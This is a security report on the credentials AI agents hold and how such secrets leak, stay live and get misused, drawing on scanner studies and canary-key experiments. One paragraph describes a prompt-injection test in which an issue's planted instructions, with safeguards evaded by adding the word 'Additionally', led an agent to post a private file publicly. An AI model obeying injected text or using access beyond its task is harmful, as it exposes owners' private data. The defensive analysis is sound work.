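# Credential hygiene for AI agents: evidence from machine identity failures

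## The credentials an AI agent uses

An AI agent is a program that sends text to a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies, such as running a command, searching a database or sending a message. Many of those actions require access to restricted systems, so the agent needs credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens. Software used credentials long before agents existed. For example, a backup script uses one to copy files to cloud storage, and a web shop uses one to charge a customer's card. The security industry calls an identity that belongs to software rather than a person a *machine identity* or non-human identity.

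Most of these credentials are *secrets*, strings that grant access to whoever presents them. They vary widely in who issues them, how much they permit and how long they last. A single ordinary task can involve many kinds.

### One task and its five credentials

In an invented example, Ana, a developer at a company that sells concert tickets, asks the coding agent on her laptop to fix a bug that shows customers the wrong refund when they cancel an order. The agent reads the bug report in the company's issue tracker, looks up some affected orders in a database, and calls a model to work out a fix. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a colleague reviews it.

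The simplest credential is the one the agent uses to call the model, which it does at every step of the job. The model runs on its maker's servers, and each request carries an API key, a long random string that Ana's company generated on the maker's website. Ana keeps the key in an environment variable, a named value that her operating system passes to the programs she starts. The key is a *static key*, which stays valid until someone revokes (disables) it. It is also a *bearer token*, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define as a token that anyone in possession can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". If a stranger sends requests with Ana's key, the model's maker will answer them without asking for further proof and bill her company.

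The agent reads the issue through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP the industry standard for connecting agents to applications, though Anthropic created the protocol and is not a neutral judge. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to agents, and the company behind the issue tracker runs one on the internet.

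Ana could in principle give the agent her tracker password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, sets out why that is a bad idea. The agent would have to store the password. It would gain everything Ana can do in the tracker, with no time limit, and she could not cut it off without changing the password for every other program that relied on it. OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with a token that covers only part of her access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adapts OAuth for remote servers, and in Ana's case the exchange runs as follows:

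1. The agent sends the tracker's MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply leads the agent to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens for the tracker.
2. The agent opens Ana's browser at the authorization server's login page. Ana logs in there, so her password never passes through the agent, and she approves the access that the agent has requested.
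3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a code.
4. The agent trades the code for an *access token*, adding a value that only the program that began the exchange could know. The authorization server may issue a *refresh token* as well.
5. The agent repeats its first request with the access token attached, and the MCP server returns the issue.

The access token has a *scope*, the list of actions and resources it permits. Ana's token permits only reading issues. It lasts an hour, as in Jones and Hardt's sample reply. When it expires, the agent presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token, so Ana does not have to log in again every hour. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent never sends it to the tracker. MCP also requires each server to reject any token not issued specifically for it, which stops a thief from using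 the tracker's token elsewhere. All of this applies only to servers that use authorization, which the protocol makes optional.

The database is an older system, and the company protects it in an older way. An administrator gave the refund software a *service account*, which is an account for a program, with its own permissions and credentials. The account's username and password are in the project's .env file, a plain text file of settings, and the password has no expiry date. The agent reaches the database without OAuth, through a second MCP server, a small program on Ana's laptop. Under the MCP specification, local servers like this one should take their credentials from the environment, so the password is loaded from the file into an environment variable and then sent to the database.

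The agent loads an *agent skill* for the pull request. An agent skill is a package of written instructions and code for performing a task. This one describes how Ana's team names its branches and includes a script that runs the tests and submits the change. The script uses a GitHub personal access token that Ana created for the agent and pasted into an MCP configuration file, because the skill has no credential of its own.

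Such a token acts for the person who made it. It can never do more than that person can, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, and its permissions limit it further. The older "classic" tokens can access every repository in the user's account and in the organizations the user has access to. Ana chose the newer fine-grained type and limited it to one repository. She started from a GitHub template for updating code and opening a pull request, which grants write access to the code, to pull requests and to workflow files, the scripts that GitHub runs automatically. The template's description advises users to remove the workflow permission if they do not need it, but Ana kept it. GitHub allows tokens that never expire unless the organization forbids them, but Ana accepted a 30-day lifetime.

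| Step | Credential | Issuer | Where it sits | What it permits | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the model | API key | The model's maker | Environment variable | Any model request, at the company's expense | Never, until someone revokes it |
| Read the issue | OAuth access token | The tracker's authorization server | The agent's credential store | Reading issues | After one hour |
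| Renew that access | OAuth refresh token | The tracker's authorization server | The agent's credential store | Obtaining new access tokens | After 90 days, or when Ana disconnects the agent |
| Query the database | Service account password | The company's database administrator | The project's .env file | Reading and changing every table | Never, until someone changes it |
| Open the pull request | GitHub personal access token | GitHub, at Ana's request | MCP configuration file | Writing code, pull requests and workflow files in one repository | After 30 days |

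The details are invented, but the storage places are realistic. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, lists .env files, shell history and MCP configuration files among the places where credentials are stored in plain text on the machines that agents use. It partly blames quickstart guides with instructions to paste credentials into configuration files.

If the agent ran inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, it could use a temporary token instead of Ana's. GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job that works only for the repository containing the workflow and expires when the job finishes, so nobody has to store it or remember to revoke it. Long-running agents could outlast the token, though, because on a company's own machines it lasts at most 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub recommends a personal access token or some other method.

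### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

For each request, every service in Ana's task decides separately who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). According to Rapid7, a security company, a program usually presents a credential first, the receiving system authenticates the identity behind it, an access policy determines what that identity can do, and the program acts only after that.

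The two decisions can fail separately, and web services report the failures with different codes. If the agent's access token has expired, the tracker returns status 401 and the error "invalid_token". If the token is valid but permits only reading, and the agent tries to close the issue, the tracker returns 403 and "insufficient_scope". (The official name of status 401, "Unauthorized", is confusing because the code mostly signals a failure of authentication.) The agent needs a new token after a 401 and more permission after a 403. To get more permission under MCP, the agent requests a new token whose scope combines everything it had asked for before with whatever the refused action required. This keeps users from losing access halfway through a job, but each such request also widens the agent's permissions.

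Bearer tokens provide weak authentication because anyone who has a copy can use it. When GitHub receives Ana's token, it treats the caller as Ana, but it cannot tell from the token whether the caller is Ana, her agent, or someone who copied the configuration file. The database gets even less information about the caller, because the service account doesn't represent a person. Some newer systems identify the running program itself after checking its properties (attestation), but none of the five credentials in the table works that way.

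The caller's reason for making a request also doesn't affect either decision. A request with a valid token and sufficient scope succeeds, even if the person who set up the agent would object to it.

### Leaks, orphaned credentials and over-privilege

Three failures do much of the damage with machine identities, and Ana's company could suffer all of them.

The first is a leak, in which a secret reaches someone who should not have it. Suppose Ana writes a setup script for a colleague, types the model's API key into it, and publishes the script in a public repository. A stranger copies the key and runs requests at the company's expense. Ana notices and deletes the script, but the stranger can keep using the key until someone revokes it.

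An *orphaned credential* is one that still works although its owner has left or its purpose has ended. Suppose Ana changes jobs and the company closes her accounts. Her GitHub token stops working, because GitHub ties each personal token to its user's access. But the copy of the database password in her old .env file still opens the database a year later, because the password belongs to a service account and nobody is responsible for changing it.

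*Over-privilege* means holding permissions that the task does not need. The agent had to read some orders, but the service account can change every table, so the agent could cancel a batch of real orders while trying to reproduce the refund bug. It would be using a permission that an administrator granted years earlier to save time, so the harm would not require a thief or a forgotten account.

All three problems are on the 2025 list of the ten main risks of non-human identities from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. GitGuardian notes that they appear there as secret leakage, improper offboarding and overprivileged identities. *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), a revision of the list's text, defines an identity as "orphaned" if its owner has left and nobody has taken it over, and "stale" if the service that needed it has gone. The distinction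 matters for finding such credentials, but the danger is much the same, so this report uses "orphaned credential" for both.

The failures also compound one another. When a credential leaks, neglect lets it keep working for longer, and excess permission lets the new holder do more with it. If a leaked password can only read one table and someone changes it the same afternoon, the leak is just a nuisance, but Ana's database password has neither limit.

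### Older machine identities as a comparison

Companies have run agents in large numbers for only a short time, but there are years of records on how the credentials of scripts, servers and integrations are lost and misused. Those records are relevant because agents use the same credentials. A model provider issues the same kind of API key for an agent as for a billing script. A developer creates a GitHub token the same way whether she plans to type it at a command line or give it to an agent. Agents' secrets also end up in the same .env files and environment variables as those of other software.

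People who work on machine identities already count AI agents among them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists automated agents as non-human identities, alongside service accounts, API keys and OAuth tokens. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, chief executive of the security company Orchid, describes an onboarding agent connected to HR, payroll and ticketing systems. In his example, each connection uses an OAuth token, an API key, a service account or a borrowed human account, and permissions build up until the account can do far more than the agent's original job required. Katmor has a product to sell, and his example is an illustration rather than a measurement, but an administrator who had never heard of language models would recognise both the credentials and the build-up of permissions.

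Agents read text written by strangers, and some act on it. Text that causes an agent reading it to follow an attacker's instructions is called *prompt injection*. GitGuardian describes a July 2026 test by researchers at Noma Labs of GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that puts agents to work on repositories. The researchers posted an issue in a public repository with instructions to fetch information from the organization's other repositories. GitHub's safeguards should have stopped this, but after some experiments the researchers got past them by adding the word "Additionally". The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents as a public comment. The attackers didn't need to steal a secret, because the agent already had permission to read the private repository and they only had to influence how it used that permission. A conventional script with the same access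 would have treated the issue as data. Ana's agent also reads issues, and a secret that enters its context, the text given to the model, could leak the same way.

The other reason is that agents choose their own actions. A backup script runs the same commands every night, so an administrator can read its code, or a month of its logs, and remove every permission it does not use. Ana's agent may need the orders table on Monday and a workflow file on Tuesday, and no one can list its needs in advance with much confidence, so administrators are tempted to grant everything it might need. Excess permissions are also a more immediate hazard with an agent. The backup script's mostly go unused until an attacker takes over the script or steals its password, while an agent can find and use its own while trying to finish an ordinary job.

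The older records are therefore more reliable on some questions than on others. A leaked API key keeps working for as long as its issuer and whoever should revoke it allow, and it hardly matters whether a script or an agent held it. The harm from an unneeded permission, however, depends on how the holder behaves, and experience with scripts probably makes agents look safer than they are.

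## How often keys leak and where they are found

Published counts of leaked secrets come from scanners, which are programs that search code, files or web pages for strings that look like credentials. Scanners' criteria for a credential differ so much that two scanners can report totals hundreds of times apart for the same files, so a total means little unless the reader knows how it was produced.

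### How a string becomes a counted leak

Ana published her setup script with the model's API key inside. A scanner starts by comparing each line of the script with a list of patterns. Many providers make this easy by giving their keys a fixed prefix. Key identifiers for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, start with "AKIA", and live secret keys for Stripe, the payment company, start with "sk_live". Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, searched public GitHub code for 19 types of key, all with formats that ordinary text was unlikely to match by chance.

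Looser search patterns return many false positives. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source scanner TruffleHog over the landing pages of about 10 million websites. TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub tokens accepts strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, so it also matches many of the session numbers and file fingerprints that are common on web pages. Of the 1.9 million candidates it found, 119 were working tokens. A Telegram token consists of a number, a colon and a key, which is a much rarer combination, and 186 of the 219 candidates worked.

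Passwords and home-made tokens have no fixed format, so scanners look for randomness instead. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of the string's characters that are x. A string of one repeated character scores 0 bits, and a string of sixteen different characters scores 4. Machine-generated keys should score higher than ordinary words, but the measure is crude. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, give the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1 bits, almost the same as a random string of 47 characters. Scanners also flag the identifiers that Git assigns to every saved change, which look random but don't give access to anything.

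Filters then remove obvious false matches. Meli and colleagues dropped any string with unusual entropy for its type, a common English word of five letters or more, or a run such as "AAAA" or "ABCD". Because their search patterns were strict, the filters removed under 1% of the distinct strings from their live search of GitHub. In *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) searched container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. They got about 14 million matches, many of them copies, and filtering left 55,265 distinct secrets. The most frequent match, a sample AWS key from a library's documentation, appeared 291,949 times. Other false matches included DNA sequences.

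The last step is a live validity check. The scanner uses the candidate key to send its provider a harmless request, such as asking AWS which account the key belongs to, and a successful reply shows that the key works. Demir and colleagues started with about 2 million candidates from 14 providers and ended with 1,748 working keys, or 0.09%. The check removes strings that were never keys, but also real keys that have since been revoked. Only 181 of 1,037 OpenAI candidates worked, and the researchers attribute most of the failures to well-formed keys that were already inactive. A count of live keys therefore understates how many people have leaked a key. Meli's and Dahlmanns's teams did not test the keys they found, for ethical reasons, so their totals include an unknown number of inactive ones.

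### Different scanners on the same files

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 GitHub repositories in which reviewers had labelled 15,084 real secrets by hand. GitHub's own scanner raised 1,721 alerts, and about 75% of them were correct (its precision), but it found only 36% of the distinct secrets (its recall). The commercial tool SpectralOps found 67% of the distinct secrets, but it raised 1,547,994 alerts, and 99% of them were wrong. Alerts missing from the labelled list counted as false even if they were real secrets the reviewers had overlooked, which could lower the measured precision but hardly explain such a large gap between the two tools.

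More recent tests show the same spread. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran three scanners on the same 292,527 lines of code from four projects, and they reported between 0.034 and 0.233 findings per thousand lines. The scanner with the lowest rate reported ten findings, all of them false. Scanners also miss many credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on web applications with 194 known credentials. One scanner, Titus, found only a fifth of the credentials, although 78% of its reports were correct.

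### Public GitHub

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The company scanned about 1.94 billion commits.

GitGuardian uses specific detectors for the keys of known providers and generic detectors for passwords, private keys and custom tokens. It accepts matches from its most reliable detectors directly. For error-prone detectors, it counts a secret only if it judges the first occurrence valid. A machine-learning model then removes harmless lookalikes, and the company leaves out repositories with extreme leak rates. The 28.65 million figure is therefore a count of filtered detections, many of which may never have been tested against a live service.

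GitGuardian sells scanners, so it benefits from a large and growing total. It says its filter is about 99% precise, but that figure comes from internal evaluations. The only outside check among the studies discussed here is Basak's 2023 test, in which the company's command-line tool had a precision of 19% and a recall of 46%. That test predates the current filter and used the harsh scoring described above, so it does not refute the newer figure.

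Leaked secrets rose by a record amount in 2025 because more people wrote more code, not because the average developer became more careless. GitGuardian reports that public commits rose 43% that year and active developers rose 33%. Secrets per thousand commits fell slightly, from about 15.7 to 14.8, and secrets per active developer stayed at about 1.25. Since 2021, however, leaked secrets have grown 152% and the number of developers 98%, so leaks per developer have risen.

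Changes in the detectors can also look like changes in behaviour. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many for AI services, and the share of secrets found by specific detectors rose from 46.3% to 55.4%. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 to keep the years comparable, so combining figures from different editions of its report gives the wrong trend. Basak and colleagues quote the original result for 2022 as over 10 million secrets, up 67% on the year before. The revised figures are 11 million for 2021 and 14 million for 2022, an increase of about 27%.

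In 2025, 5.6% of the public repositories that GitGuardian monitored exposed at least one secret. The closest academic figure is from Meli and colleagues, who searched an April 2018 snapshot of 3.4 million openly licensed repositories and found matches in 1.5%. A lower share is expected because they looked for far fewer kinds of secret and did not look for passwords. They also collected files for nearly six months through GitHub's search function, using queries such as "api_key". In that collection, 16% of repositories had a match, a higher share because the queries selected files likely to contain secrets.

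### Internal repositories, messages and exposed servers

GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of internal repositories, which only a company's own staff can open. That is almost six times the public share. GitGuardian attributes the difference to developers taking less care where they expect no outsiders. That is plausible, but the two groups of repositories may differ in other ways. GitGuardian can read internal repositories only with a company's permission, so these probably belong to its customers, and a company that already suspects a problem is more likely to buy a scanner. Public GitHub also includes many small exercises and abandoned projects that never needed a credential.

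Secrets also leak outside code. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 arose entirely in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people paste keys while fixing something urgent. Another 68% arose only in code, and 4% in both. A company that scans only its repositories would therefore miss more than a quarter of these incidents. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code, but it used its own risk score.

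Keys also leak in bug reports, which Ana's agent reads. *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024) lists 5,256 leaks in the issue reports of 26,732 repositories. The paper concludes that small projects are more prone to leaks, probably because larger ones have better reviews. Its data only partly support this. The smallest repositories averaged about 0.31 leaks each, more than mid-sized ones, but the largest averaged 0.32.

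An organization's secrets can also leak through a repository it does not control. In May 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept credentials for several highly privileged AWS accounts and many internal systems in a public GitHub repository. A year earlier, according to the same site, an employee of the AI company xAI leaked a key on GitHub that could have let strangers query the company's private models for two months.

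Some private servers are open to the internet by mistake. GitGuardian searched for self-hosted GitLab code servers and Docker container image registries that anyone could read without logging in. It found 80,000 secrets on them, of which about 10,000 worked. On the GitLab servers, 12% of 57,000 secrets worked, and in the Docker images, 15% of 23,000 did.

Those rates look low partly because the totals include secrets that GitGuardian cannot test automatically. About 37,000 of the GitLab secrets and 14,000 of the Docker secrets were of this generic kind. If all the working keys were among the rest, about 34% of the testable GitLab secrets and 38% of the testable Docker secrets were live. The rates also varied widely by type of key. Among tokens for code-hosting services, 2% of those on GitLab and 40% of those in Docker images worked. For cloud credentials, the rates were 47% and 60%. GitGuardian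 suggests that more of the keys in Docker images work because images are closer to production, where programs need working keys.

### Developers' machines and build servers

An attack in November 2025 gave a rare view of the secrets people keep on their machines, beyond those they publish in repositories. The attackers put malicious code, known as Shai-Hulud 2, into packages on npm, the registry JavaScript developers install libraries from. When someone installed an infected package, the code collected environment files, searched the machine for secrets, and posted the results in public GitHub repositories that it created with stolen tokens.

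GitGuardian rescanned this stolen data with its own detectors. The data came from 6,943 machines and contained 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets. At least 3,760 still worked when the company checked them, and more probably worked on the day of the attack, before any owners had revoked their keys. GitHub tokens were the most common type of working secret.

Each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs, editor settings and tool caches. Deleting a key from one file therefore gives little protection if an attacker can read the others. A scanner that counts every occurrence would also make this leak look nine times larger than one that counts unique secrets.

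The secrets were unevenly spread across the machines. GitGuardian puts the share of machines with more than ten secrets at 44% on its web page and about 30% in its full report. The breakdown by machine supports the higher figure. The breakdown must include copies or secrets shared between machines, because otherwise the 405 machines with over 100 secrets each would alone exceed the total number of unique secrets.

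Build servers, which automatically test and package code, made up 59% of the machines. Whole teams rely on them, and they often hold the credentials for publishing software. The sample includes only machines that installed an infected JavaScript package, so it is not typical of computers in general, but it is fairly close to the machines on which coding agents work. An agent on such a machine could read many of the files that the malware read. The malware did not search the folders where agents keep their memory.

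### Container images and web pages

Estimates of the share of container images that contain secrets range from under a tenth to over three quarters. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 8.5% of 337,171 images, with 9.0% on Docker Hub, the main public registry, and 6.3% on private registries that were open to the internet. GitGuardian puts the share on exposed private registries at 18%. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) reports that TruffleHog flagged 76.9% of 52,895 heavily used images.

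The last figure is a poor measure of leaks. Kapelinski and colleagues checked a random sample of 1,100 detections by hand and found three plausible live credentials. The other 99.7% were mostly package checksums and operating-system data, along with test files and placeholders. Another scanner, Dockle, reported a credential in a file or environment variable in 19.5% of the images, but the researchers did not check those reports by hand. The rise from 8.5% in 2023 to 76.9% in 2026 comes almost entirely from a difference in filtering, so it does not show a trend.

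Demir and colleagues found the 1,748 working keys on 9,804 websites, about one site in a thousand. There are more sites than keys because many sites load the same script from another company. One key in such a script accounted for 3,752 cases. Some of the keys belonged to major organisations, including a bank that regulators class as important to the whole financial system.

Most of these leaks would not show up in a scan of source code. About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript files, and at least 62% of those were in bundles, which build tools create by combining many scripts into one. Even if a developer correctly writes only the name of an environment variable in the code, a misconfigured build tool can replace the name with the key itself, which the site then sends to every visitor. Eight of the 40 site owners who explained their leaks blamed bundling.

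| Source | Population | What counted as a secret | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues | 3.4 million licensed GitHub repositories, 2018 | Matches with 19 strict formats | 1.5% of repositories |
| GitGuardian | Public GitHub repositories, 2025 | Filtered detections, including generic secrets | 5.6% of repositories |
| GitGuardian | Internal repositories, 2025 | Hardcoded secrets that its detectors found | 32.2% of repositories |
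| Dahlmanns and colleagues | 337,171 container images, public and private | Filtered matches, no live check | 8.5% of images |
| GitGuardian | Images on exposed private registries, 2025 | Detections, live or not | 18% of images |
| Kapelinski and colleagues | 52,895 heavily used Docker Hub images, 2026 | Raw scanner hits | 76.9% of images |
| Demir and colleagues | Landing pages of about 10 million websites, 2025 | Working keys for 14 providers | 0.1% of websites |

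### Harmless keys and untestable ones

Some real keys are not sensitive. Software libraries include private keys for their own tests, and some services issue keys meant for public web pages. Meli and colleagues reviewed 240 candidates by hand and estimated that 89% of all the secrets they collected were sensitive. But the sample contained only AWS keys and RSA private keys, and the team assumed that other keys were similar. Two thirds of the 201,642 unique secrets were Google API keys and Google OAuth identifiers, and the identifiers are often not secret. The 89% estimate is therefore weakly supported for most of the collection.

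The number of owners helps indicate whether a leaked key is sensitive. A key that appears in many people's repositories is probably a shared test key, while a key meant to be private should have a single owner. In Meli's review, 92% of the AWS keys with one owner were sensitive, compared with 67% of those with several. In the container study by Dahlmanns and colleagues, 95% of the private keys counted appeared in only one owner's images, which suggests that most were not shared test keys.

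Owners do not reliably know whether an exposed key is harmless. When Demir and colleagues contacted owners of exposed keys, some replied that the keys were public or read-only by design. One company's claim was reasonable, because its AWS key could only add data to a single stream. Several others did not know what their keys allowed. A developer of firmware for radio transmitters said that an exposed GitHub token could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access.

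Live checks can miss working credentials because they cover only the providers for which someone has written a test. TruffleHog recognised 557 types of credential on the websites, but Demir and colleagues tested only those of 14 providers, so their count of 1,748 is a minimum. GitGuardian reports that 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no validity check, and that about 10% of the valid ones pose little risk. Although it uses both figures to argue for the risk scoring it sells, the gap in coverage is real.

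No provider can confirm whether a private key is live, so Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the internet for servers that used the keys they had found. The scan found 740 of the 52,107 private keys in use, protecting 275,269 servers. It could not detect keys that people use to log in to a server, so some of the others may also have been live. Ana's database password would be just as hard to test from outside the company's network, so a count of confirmed live keys would leave it out even though it gives access to every table.

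## What happens to a key after it leaks

The damage from a leaked key depends mostly on whether an outsider uses it before its owner or issuer revokes it. If Ana revokes the model's API key before anyone copies it from her published script, she loses a few minutes' work. If a stranger copies it first, revoking it only limits how much she is charged. Researchers measure how quickly outsiders act by planting keys and waiting for someone to use them, and how quickly owners act by testing leaked keys again months or years later. On GitHub, outsiders begin using leaked keys within minutes, while about three quarters of keys still work a month after the leak.

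### Planting keys as bait

A *canary key* is a working but harmless key that a researcher plants to record who uses it and when. The *time to first use* is the time between the key's exposure and an outsider's first attempt to use it. Most experimenters plant AWS keys, because they can see the time of each request, the internet address it came from and the software that sent it. The first request is usually the same harmless account query that scanners send to check whether a key works.

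Cybenari, a security consultancy, put a different canary key in each of about a dozen public places. According to *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, the researcher's account reposted on prog.world, the researcher copied an open-source project for GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, added a configuration file containing the key, and published the copy as a new repository. For npm and PyPI, the registry for Python packages, the researcher published small programs with the key in the code. ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials* lists the shortest times before someone used a key: under 60 seconds on npm, 119 seconds on PyPI, 127 seconds on GitHub and 50 minutes on the text-sharing site Pastebin. A key on a web server lasted 47 hours, and one in a Docker Hub image lasted 6.9 days. Nobody used the keys on GitLab or Bitbucket, or a second Pastebin key protected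 by the password "123456".

Clutch Security spread AWS keys over a similar range of sites in 2024 and got nearly opposite results for some of them. According to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024), attackers used keys from GitHub and Docker Hub within a few minutes, and keys from PyPI and Pastebin within several hours. They took one to five days to use keys from GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and several other sites. Nobody used the keys on npm. Clutch's keys opened real but isolated cloud accounts, so the company could watch attackers explore the accounts, gain more permissions and try to run expensive jobs.

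For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), the start-up Codatus put a live AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and made each repository public for a fixed period. It tested five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories for each. The earliest use came six minutes after a repository became public, and most first uses came at about eight minutes. No outsider reached the keys in the 60-second group.

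Outsiders used the Codatus keys 139 times. Of those uses, 126 came from one operation at two internet addresses, which only checked repeatedly that the keys worked. Another eight came from a machine running the scanner TruffleHog, and the remaining five came from a program that requested lists of the account's servers and databases. These three sources reached 32, 8 and 2 repositories respectively, so at least 33 of the 75 keys went unused.

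Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, planted canary keys in one public repository each on GitHub, GitLab, and Bitbucket. Its *Leaked and Still Live* reports 43 uses in the first hour on GitHub, two on GitLab, and none in 48 hours on Bitbucket. The company attributes the difference to how easily a program can find new code on each site. GitHub publishes a live feed of new commits. GitLab lets a program filter projects by recent activity, which takes more work, and Bitbucket has no such filter.

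| Where the key was | Clutch Security | Cybenari | Truffle Security | Codatus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A few minutes | 127 seconds | 43 uses in the first hour | Earliest 6 minutes, most about 8 |
| GitLab | 1 to 5 days | Never | 2 uses in the first hour | Not tested |
| Bitbucket | Not tested | Never | None in 48 hours | Not tested |
| Docker Hub | A few minutes | 6.9 days | Not tested | Not tested |
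| PyPI | Several hours | 119 seconds | Not tested | Not tested |
| npm | Never | Under 60 seconds | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pastebin | Several hours | 50 minutes | Not tested | Not tested |

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the spread comes from small samples. Cybenari used only one key on almost every site, and a second key might have given a very different time. The difference between the week Cybenari measured on Docker Hub and the few minutes Clutch measured could be partly due to chance.

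The experimenters also disagree about who counts as an outsider. Many of the first users are security services. Noah Pack, a student, put a canary key on GitHub for *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (2024). Alerts began within minutes, and almost all came from one company. A researcher interviewed in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) said that AWS itself tests a key almost as soon as it appears on GitHub, because GitHub forwards anything that looks like a key, and that GitGuardian's tests follow within seconds. McDaniel (2023), of GitGuardian, advises against planting canary keys in public places for this reason. Codatus counted AWS separately, which may be one reason its earliest time is longer than Cybenari's.

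The results differ most for npm. Some services automatically download and run every new package, and running Cybenari's package was enough to trigger its key, so an alert within a minute may not have come from a thief. The researcher acknowledges this, but also saw one address repeatedly use keys from both npm and PyPI, which looks more like an attacker. If Clutch only stored its npm key in a file, running the package would not have triggered it, which would explain why Clutch received no alert.

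The way a key becomes public also matters. Cybenari published new repositories, while Codatus switched existing ones from private to public. Peternovakdev, the forum user who ran the Codatus test, had expected 60 seconds to be enough and suspected that repositories switched this way show up after a delay. Truffle Security notes that some scanners recognise canary keys and leave them alone, so these keys can also make a site look safer than it is.

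Despite these differences, in Pack's test and the four in the table, the first use of a key leaked on GitHub came within minutes or, in Truffle Security's case, within the first hour. That result is reliable enough to plan around. No comparable figure exists for npm, Docker Hub or GitLab, so an owner should not count on a delay there.

The first use of a leaked key often does no immediate harm. In the Codatus test, 134 of the 139 uses only confirmed that a key worked. But someone who has confirmed a key can keep it for later, and the attackers in Clutch's accounts went further than checking. In the Cybenari experiment, one of the more common requests was an attempt to run a machine-learning model, which is how a stranger would run up a bill with Ana's API key.

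### How long leaked keys keep working

Owners are much slower to act. Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, tracked 10,000 working secrets that appeared on public GitHub in autumn 2023 and tested each one every day for 31 days. At the end, 74% still worked. The title overstates this result, since a month of data cannot show that owners will never revoke those keys. Most owners who revoked a key did so in the first three days.

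In autumn 2025, Truffle Security scanned GitLab and Bitbucket, found about 22,000 working secrets, and reported them to users and partner companies so that someone could revoke them. Six months later, 80.9% still worked, and 63.7% of the developers had made no attempt to fix the leak. The company did not compare these results with those of owners who received no warning, so it cannot say how much its reports helped. At most, they account for the 19% of secrets that stopped working.

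GitGuardian has followed one group of secrets for longer. Of those it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. The loss during that year, as a share of the secrets that still worked at its start, is

1 − 64/70 ≈ 0.086,

or roughly 9%. The true rate is probably a little lower, because the first percentage is rounded up and the second rounded down. At 9% a year, half of the surviving secrets would still work more than seven years later.

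The rate was higher at first. The group must have lost an average of 11% to 16% a year to fall from 100% to 70% in the two to three years before January 2025. The early drop was even steeper in Leon's data. If owners had kept revoking keys at the first month's pace, under 3% would have survived a year. Owners who are going to revoke their keys seem to do so early, leaving mostly keys whose owners will not. GitGuardian's figures for other years fit this pattern. Of the secrets from 2025, 77% were still valid, compared with 70% from 2024 and 66% from 2023.

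The three studies do not form a single survival curve for leaked keys. The share of keys still working was 74% after one month, 81% after six months and 64% after three to four years. A survival curve cannot rise, because a revoked key does not start working again.

The results can't be combined into one curve because the studies started measuring at different times. Leon began when each key appeared. Truffle Security began when its scan found the key, and its collection covers 16 years of code, so its sample misses keys that their owners had quickly revoked. GitGuardian began with secrets that were valid in 2022. The studies also cover different mixes of key types and different sites. Truffle Security found that an AWS key leaked on GitHub was about four times as likely to end up revoked as one leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket.

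Many of the leaked keys that still work belong to projects that nobody uses. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) retested 10,616 AWS keys that had surfaced in public over the previous four years and found that 88% still worked. The median age was five years among working keys whose creation date the company could read. Among accounts whose spending it could read, the median for July 2026 was three cents, so the share of keys that still work overstates how many owners stand to lose much. However, 50 accounts had spent more than $1,000 that month.

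Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives a median exposure of 784 days for working credentials in public GitHub code. The company counted only credentials that still worked, so despite the title, the figure doesn't show how many other credentials their owners had revoked.

### Why removing the key from view does not help

Many owners who notice a leak remove the key from public view but don't revoke it. In Leon's study, more than half of the keys that owners had removed from GitHub still worked.

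The most common mistake is to remove the key only from the current version of the file. If a developer replaces an API key in a script with the name of an environment variable, Git still keeps the earlier version, and anyone with access to the repository can read the key there. Truffle Security found this mistake in 33% of the repositories with live secrets. In 5.9%, a developer removed a secret and then added the same secret or another one to the code.

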